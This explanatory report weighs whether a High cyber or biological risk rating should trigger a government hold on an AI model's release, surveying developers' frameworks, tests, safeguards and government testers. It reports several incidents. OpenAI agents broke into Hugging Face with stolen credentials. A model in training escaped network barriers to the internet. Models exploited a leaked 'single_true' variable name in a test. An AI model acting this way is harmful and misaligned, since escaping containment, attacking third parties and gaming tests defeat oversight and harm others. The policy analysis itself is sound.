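# Should a High rating for cyber or biological risk trigger a government hold on an AI model's release?

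## What is being asked, and who takes part in a release

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test how much each new one could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they grade the results themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. Other developers use roughly equivalent grades. The question is whether a High rating in either field should stop a developer from releasing a model until a government has tested it.

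In the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a High rating does not automatically trigger a government hold. The federal government tests models before release, but the tests are voluntary. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing hacking ability. Officials had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check which models the framework covered or what a bad result would lead to.

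### From the end of training to general release

A model reaches the public in stages, and many people have used it by then. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, when staff train and test the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own structure. The steps below follow the usual order, but they overlap in practice. Testing, for example, starts during training and continues after release.

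A model has much wider reach in internal use than in training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in its account of the same post, explains that OpenAI's employees can then let the model work on the open internet and in the company's message channels, code and internal systems, which raises the risk. A model with strong hacking abilities can do damage before any customer has seen it, and sometimes before employees have started using it. A rule that applied only at release would have prevented neither of two incidents involving OpenAI's models in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 20 September, a model still in training got past OpenAI's network barriers through a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet; OpenAI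 then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Developers also use new models to help build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to try waiting 14 days after a frontier model finishes training before using it in that work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

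The rating comes from capability tests. The developer's staff give the model tasks that resemble parts of an attack and see how far it gets. They commonly switch off or weaken its safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Agents are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed in the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), points out that older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight can pass the test despite making a serious mistake on the way. According to the article, no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

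The developer builds safeguards next, or in parallel. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. It may also check who its account holders are. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Its staff then test the safeguards for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past them. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Poor results can delay a launch. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models required, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

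Outside testers, which include government bodies and private research groups, see the model on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI has agreements with four private groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive: intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The four groups' assignments are also mostly in alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, so their work bears only indirectly on whether a stranger could use the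 model to make a weapon. A company may also ignore what testers report. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi grants that the major laboratories already test before release and that outside testing is now expected, but doubts that the tests have any force.

Developers then gave many of the strongest models of 2026 only to vetted users at first, which is called a restricted release. In the spring, Anthropic gave a select group of approved organisations access to Mythos, a model it called far ahead of others in cybersecurity. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google did something similar on 30 September, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. A developer with a short list of known users can watch closely what they do and cut off their access.

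General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The developer usually still runs the model on its own computers, so it can tighten a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. People can run it on their own machines, where the developer's classifiers can't screen the traffic, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copies. A hold on an open-weight model is therefore useful only before publication, whereas a hold on a hosted model can come a month late and still have some effect, because the developer can take the model offline. Releasing the weights only to vetted users is also fragile, since a single leak amounts to general release.

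### Uplift, capability and the risk that remains

The ratings are based on an estimate of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools provide. Someone with modest programming skills who wants to break into a company's network can already make some progress with search engines and ready-made hacking tools. A model that finds an unreported flaw in the company's software and writes the code to exploit it gets them further, and the difference is the uplift. In biology, the person might have some laboratory training and want to produce a dangerous pathogen. Published papers cover much of the theory, so the uplift would come mostly from practical help, such as working out why an experiment failed.

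Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same harmless stand-in task, one group with the model and one without. If 5 people in 100 succeed without it and 20 in 100 succeed with it (the figures are invented), the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the comparison group may use that one, and the new model's measured uplift falls towards zero even though its abilities have not changed.

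A High rating describes capability, roughly what a model could help a determined person do if it had no safeguards. The risk of releasing the model also depends on its safeguards. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choice of safeguards, and the way they test them, determine whether someone can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Two models with the same rating can therefore carry very different risks if one has good classifiers and account checks and anyone can download the other for free.

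Developers already act on this distinction. Anthropic paused general releases because its classifiers fell short, and better classifiers would end the pause without any change in the models' capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical, the grade above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the company's own rules, the rating required stronger safeguards for release but did not by itself rule a release out.

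Much of the dispute over holds depends on how far one trusts that reasoning. If the safeguards work, a hold triggered by the rating delays a model whose dangerous abilities few users could reach. A sceptic will reply that the developer that judged the safeguards also wants to sell the model, and that a single universal jailbreak or theft of the weights would give an attacker the full capability. The sceptic therefore wants someone independent to test the safeguards, and sees a High rating as a reasonable sign that the test is worth the wait.

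### Three kinds of delay

A government hold is a binding order or rule that temporarily bars a developer from releasing a model or keeping it available. The June 2026 order concerning Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is relevant to the legal question of how far American officials can already impose such a hold.

A requested delay is a delay or restriction that a government asks for without a binding order. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. To customers, this can look much like a hold, but a company that refuses has not broken an order, though it may lose goodwill.

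A company can lift a delay it has imposed on itself whenever it likes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra this autumn, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic has several such delays in effect, and press accounts have mixed them up. On 30 November Amodei announced a postponement of at least six weeks. Johnson described it as a delay to a model's public release, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and InfoCom both report that it applies to training. According to InfoCom, Anthropic moved the first large phase of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The pause on general releases is a separate decision, as was a temporary limit on employees' use of a frontier model while the company strengthened its monitoring. Only the pause on general releases resembles a release hold.

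### The government testers

The American body that tests models is a small centre in the Commerce Department, best known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it at the start of President Trump's second term. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private companies.

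CAISI sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden years, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May 2026, when it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Without a developer's consent, the centre can examine only publicly available models, including every open-weight model. It cannot make a company hand over a model before release or order the company to wait. Amodei suggested in November that new legislation could let the centre determine when a pause is warranted.

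The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and in the autumn its officials began reporting informally to a White House office, the Associated Press found. In June administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and in November it was still publishing none. If every High-rated model had to wait for a government test, the testing would fall to this small centre, whose findings the public does not currently see.

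The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is CAISI's counterpart and has roughly eight times its budget. Like CAISI, it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It has no power to demand a model or block a release, so a developer that refuses it access can still launch.

### The answers on offer

Some think release should remain the developer's decision, with government testing voluntary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned in Fortune (2026) that an approval agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Others want a High rating to trigger a mandatory hold while a government or a licensed tester examines the model. This goes further than Amodei's proposal in June, which called for compulsory third-party tests and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic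 CEO says government should be able to block new models*). Still others would base the hold on something other than the rating, such as how well the safeguards withstand attack, or would start it before release, when a company first trains a model or uses it internally.

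## How developers grade cyber and biological capability

A model gets a High rating when its developer decides that it has crossed a threshold the developer set. The terms High and Critical come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Both ratings concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary fraud and the theft of one firm's customer records fall well short of that, so a model can be useful to petty criminals and still rate below High.

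### What High and Critical mean at OpenAI

The table breaks each threshold into the person helped, the act, and the comparison. "None named" marks an element that the wording lacks.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | A novice: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
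| Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat | None named |
| High, cyber | None named | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Existing bottlenecks to scaling up operations |
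| Critical, cyber | Nobody; or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets | None named |

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (in effect, uplift) that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI's definition of a novice assumes some technical background.

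The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so a rival giving away an equally capable model does not exempt a new model from a High rating. The company considers rivals' models only later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

A model reaches Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a threat comparable to a new agent in the top class used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Agents in that class spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect. A model also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools, it could carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat with no human involved.

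A model could give dangerous help that neither threshold covers, such as letting a trained virologist produce a known pathogen in half the time. High covers help to novices, and Critical covers new threats or full automation. A model that sped up the virologist's work would probably help novices too and be rated High for that reason, but outsiders couldn't tell from the rating whether it helps experts.

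A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whoever is using it. The threshold doesn't refer to novices or to a date. OpenAI worries that automation could multiply familiar kinds of attack until defenders can't keep up. The wording doesn't specify how hardened a "reasonably hardened" target must be or which flaws are operationally relevant, so competent testers could disagree about both. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had left the details of its capability tests out of the document.

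To be rated Critical, a model must do the work itself in one of two ways. It can develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, at all levels of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack when a person supplies only the goal.

### Which version applies

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI cut the scale to two levels, each tied to specific commitments, and dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its operations. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and demoted nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects.

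OpenAI has since promised to rewrite its framework. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way, now that models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the next framework would combine safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI was still drafting the framework on 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for documenting safety before a training run continues.

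Version 2 is apparently still in force, as no replacement appears to have come out by early December. Since August OpenAI has isolated models more strictly during training, widened its monitoring and demanded stronger evidence of alignment, but it has not changed the thresholds. When it graded its Astra model in September, it used almost the same wording for the Critical cyber threshold as in April 2025.

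In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it had done so.

### Other developers' scales

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each set their own thresholds. The developers borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which risks to track, and describes its own capability and safeguards reports as parallel to Anthropic's. But the developers do not share a common scale. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons.

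Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to translate between developers' rating scales. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) Anthropic found that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

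Both findings can be true, because a well-funded group might get a great deal of help with known methods and still be unable to make anything new. CB-2 depends on novelty, so the amount of help does not by itself determine whether a model meets it.

The result does not convert directly into OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's High requires help to novices, but the finding concerns well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's Critical requires either a new threat or a model that works alone, and "CB-2 not crossed" covers only novelty. A regulator who wanted to know whether Mythos 5 was High would have to reassess the underlying test results. Taken literally, a hold on any model "rated High" would apply to only one company, and that company could rename its grades.

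### From tests to a grade

OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even one that only its own staff will use. It also reassesses an existing model when a change, such as a plan to publish the weights or let customers retrain it, makes the old assessment obsolete. The rating therefore applies to a deployment, meaning the model together with its tools and terms of access.

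OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and operate a computer, as High in biology, although it had placed o3, a model from the same family, below High in all three fields. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level on tasks where searching and combining many sources helped little. The agent did better than o3 on tasks where this did help, and some of its abilities were new. A hold that applied only to newly trained models could miss this kind of change.

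Testers then try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. They run it at its highest settings with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also retrain the model as an attacker might. They also use a "helpful-only" version that almost never refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, or 63% after a correction for questions it refused. OpenAI still treats any result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways of working with the model.

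Most of the testing is automated so that staff can repeat it for each launch. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a grade. For the troubleshooting test, PhD scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the lab, altered them so that no copy existed online, and introduced realistic mistakes. Twelve other PhD experts answered the resulting 156 questions, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored well above that.

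Passing the mark does not decide the grade. Staff compile the scores, with notes on how far to trust them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". This may involve red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model, an assessment by an outside organisation, or a study in a real laboratory. The group then weighs all the evidence together, without a formula, and sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

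OpenAI involves outsiders when it thinks their help is warranted and available, but nothing in this procedure gives them a vote. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The company answered that the team, which did the groundwork, still exists, as Constantin recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

### Precautionary grades

OpenAI first gave a model a High rating in biology on 17 July 2025, as a precaution. The threshold for that rating is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent met this threshold, but treated it as High anyway and activated the safeguards for that rating.

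The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus answers (80%).

Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They thought less experienced people would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months and cost thousands of dollars.

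Whether this meets the definition of High depends on who counts as a novice. A graduate student with laboratory experience has more than the "basic relevant technical background" in the definition, and an undergraduate may have about that much. The experts were confident about the graduate student and much less confident about the undergraduate.

OpenAI inferred the model's biological uplift from question sets and specialists' expectations. None of the seven kinds of biological evidence in the card was an uplift study comparing novices with and without the model. The evidence gives reasonable grounds for suspecting uplift, but it does not directly measure what the threshold describes.

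OpenAI argued that it should go ahead with the High rating because small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and each new one was only slightly better. If the company had waited for a single launch to make a dramatic difference, its models might have gradually passed the threshold without ever being rated High. This argument seems right, and it applies with more force to a fixed 2021 baseline, since every small gain counts towards the same total.

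OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had the agent. A year later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cyber. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but kept testing. On 1 September it replaced this provisional judgement with a firm one.

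A hold triggered by precautionary ratings will sometimes delay a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but a hold that excludes those ratings would not have applied to ChatGPT agent. A precautionary rating also places relatively little burden on a developer today. Once it brings weeks of compulsory delay, the developer has a reason to wait for definitive evidence before rating a model High, and in biology that evidence is slow and expensive to collect.

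### Why Astra is Critical in cyber and High in biology

Astra's two grades show the same procedure leading to a confident answer in one field and a tentative one in the other.

The cyber testing began with benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. The model receives the flawed source code and the later fix, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. Graders check 16 stages of progress, ending with the ability to run any code the attacker likes. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting.

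That perfect score could partly reflect memory. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw from its training, and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

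Expert testing supplied the strongest evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra built a complete chain of exploits against a hardened browser, which took over the host computer when the browser opened a single file. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Irregular, an outside security firm, also ran tests.

This evidence is impressive and of the right kind, because the testers watched the model do what worries people. Interpreting it still takes judgement, because Critical requires exploits across *many* hardened critical systems, and the two chains that OpenAI described in September concern one browser and one operating system. The company concluded from the evidence as a whole that the ability was general. Few would dispute that after two unplanned zero-days, but an official applying the wording literally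 might have asked for more targets.

Nobody can test the dangerous ability as directly in biology, because a successful demonstration would itself be a catastrophe, so OpenAI uses harmless stand-ins. To test for the Critical rating, it gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, three of them introduced with this model. The table gives the better of the scores reported for Astra.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra |
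|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used to carry genes will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronavirus proteins enter cells through receptors from different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

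Astra fell short of all four thresholds, three of them by a wide margin. On the viral shell task, it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. The results count against a Critical rating, but they are limited evidence on their own. The company calls its thresholds preliminary and admits that it had difficulty setting them for the three new tests, where it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. All four tasks also concern prediction and design, so they provide little evidence about the other route to Critical, in which a model runs the laboratory work from start to finish.

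A test that OpenAI retired at the same launch shows how easily such measurements go wrong. The model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and the test was meant to hide the fact that only one would. Some versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". Staff found the leak by reading transcripts. Astra scored zero anyway, below its predecessor's 7.6%, which suggests that low scores need as much checking as high ones.

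SecureBio's independent results were similarly uneven. Astra scored 57.8% on a test of practical virology, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but 61.6% on a test of rare expert knowledge, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. Notebookcheck reported that Astra's grade in biology and chemistry stayed at High. The grade also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for both kinds of risk. It gives those tests priority because it regards the biological threat as more severe.

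### Which models have reached High

OpenAI's ratings since the summer of 2025 include the following.

| Model | Launch | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cyber |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Between February and June 2026 | High in cyber |
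| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | High in cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry |

OpenAI's models reached High in cyber later than in biology. ChatGPT agent was below High in cyber, and in 2025 no model could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without being given part of the solution. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised in programming, was the first that OpenAI rated High in cyber. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that rating, according to AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI tools. In August, OpenAI confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and not Critical.

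A High trigger would have applied to all six of these launches, but the list includes only models known to have reached that grade, so it doesn't show what share of all OpenAI launches would have been held. That share depends on what counts as a launch. It is probably close to 100% if a hold covers only the most capable new model each time, but it could be well below that if each related model or product counts separately. For example, GPT-5 came out as a family that also included a faster model, and in September OpenAI added two smaller GPT-6 models and a line of always-on agents to Astra's system card within weeks of Astra's release.

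Later models are also likely to be rated High, because a successor is rarely weaker than the model it replaces and the 2021 baseline for biology does not rise as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two cyber tests it used to assess High because its models' scores had come so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between models. It is considering retiring the biology troubleshooting test too.

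In July 2025, only one OpenAI product, an unusual one, had a High rating. By the autumn of 2026, any new OpenAI flagship could be expected to receive one. A hold based on that rating would have meant at least six government examinations of OpenAI's models in under fourteen months.

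## What a High rating commits a developer to

All six of those launches went ahead. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company itself judges whether they do.

### Duties at High and at Critical

The duties grow with the grade and differ somewhat between biology and cyber.

| Rating | Duties inside the company | Duties before outsiders get access |
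|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Misuse safeguards that meet the High standard |
| High, cyber | The same security controls; before large-scale internal use, safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | Misuse safeguards that meet the High standard |
| Critical, either field | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this grade | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both in development and at release |

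A High rating commits the developer to a security standard that takes effect during development, before any customer sees the model. Much of the standard is ordinary good practice, applied strictly. Staff can access only what their jobs require, and changes to critical infrastructure need more than one person's approval. A team watches for intrusions around the clock, and independent auditors check the controls.

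The extra duty for cyber risk concerns what a model might do without a malicious user. A model that can hack might get past the barriers and monitoring OpenAI uses to contain it, and the company would then lose its means of controlling every other risk.

OpenAI can defend its misuse safeguards by showing that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm becomes too great, or that the people with access won't misuse it. One of these arguments is enough if it covers every plausible route to severe harm, so limiting access to a few trusted users can make up for weak refusals. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, looks like an example. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave it only to a small group of vetted customers.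 OpenAI credited the model with helping to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

For each safeguard, staff must choose a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. OpenAI suggests measures, such as how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak or how many accounts testers can open without detection, but doesn't publish the scores. AI Lab Watch called the High standard "super vague" and objected that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would sound adequate for any dangerous capability.

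The figures for Astra support the complaint. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. Both models also had other defences, including classifiers, so the gap in overall protection may be smaller. OpenAI still found the safeguards sufficient both times, at different grades, and an outsider cannot know what result would have stopped either launch.

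At the Critical level, OpenAI's promise appears much stronger. The company must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Version 2 of the framework doesn't specify them, so OpenAI can end the halt by doing so itself.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European Union law. Its Tier 2 and Tier 3 thresholds match High and Critical almost word for word. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it bars deployment when the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. However, it lets OpenAI approve continued development if the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. The halt at Critical, OpenAI's strictest promise, appears only in the document that the company maintains voluntarily.

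### Who can stop a launch

The Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence for a rating and also judges the safeguards. It can ask for more tests or propose more restricted access. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI says its leadership can act without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision to launch, but releases don't need its approval in advance.

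No step requires a government's consent. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing but did not offer to wait for their approval.

These arrangements can restrain a careless product team, but they protect much less against a chief executive and board who agree that a launch matters too much to delay. Supporters of a government hold have this second case in mind.

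### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports.

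The change matters because Anthropic, by its own account, rarely has such a lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing in November that six weeks was a substantial delay because American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. If a few months is too little to count as a significant lead, the condition for a pause may seldom arise.

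Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a written argument that it has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level, before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. It extended the review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research. This is close to OpenAI's rule at High, since each company's own reviewers decide whether the argument succeeds.

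### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Before using this clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it has set itself further conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
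- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause lets OpenAI adjust the level of its safeguards, but a release would still have to meet the conditions. Fortune (2025) described it more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

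The conditions protect least when the rival has been reckless. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, which is demanding if the rival is another careful company. But if the rival has published a model's weights with no working safeguards, almost any safeguard meets that requirement, and OpenAI could also argue that the danger already exists and that its own model adds little to it.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's release influenced this judgement, so its promise of public acknowledgement may cover only the most open use of rivals as a justification. In its announcements about Astra, the company relied on the strength of its safeguards and didn't use a rival to justify its decision.

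Anthropic's condition about its lead has a similar effect, but it applies to pausing, while OpenAI's clause applies to the level of safeguards. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Each company has a sensible reason for its exception, because a developer that holds back alone loses customers and may not make anyone safer. But when all three have such exceptions, each can use the others' conduct as a reason to do less.

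### Rewriting the rules

A developer can also change its framework. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change and the leadership decides, just as they do for a launch. The company has used this power to change its rule for releasing models. Fortune reported that, before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Version 2 of the framework replaced that limit with a requirement for sufficient safeguards.

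OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, has so far made its practice stricter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the rewrite as a wider tightening of standards and denied that the Hugging Face break-in was the only cause. The company's September guidelines cover only one stage of training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes their description of safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Until OpenAI finishes the new framework, many of the stricter rules exist only in blog posts, and the company could abandon them without formally amending anything.

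Anthropic reversed its pledge to pause when it rewrote its policy in February. A developer can therefore change the consequences of a rating from one model to the next without changing the threshold.

Some laws hold developers to the frameworks they publish but let developers change them. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material updates to the board committee. OpenAI has 30 days from a material update to publish the change and its justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after it has taken effect.

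### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical models for the first time in August 2026, before it had finished writing them.

Along with its provisional warning of 7 August, OpenAI announced tighter isolation of test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of its weights. Internal work on Astra had to meet these requirements or stop. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

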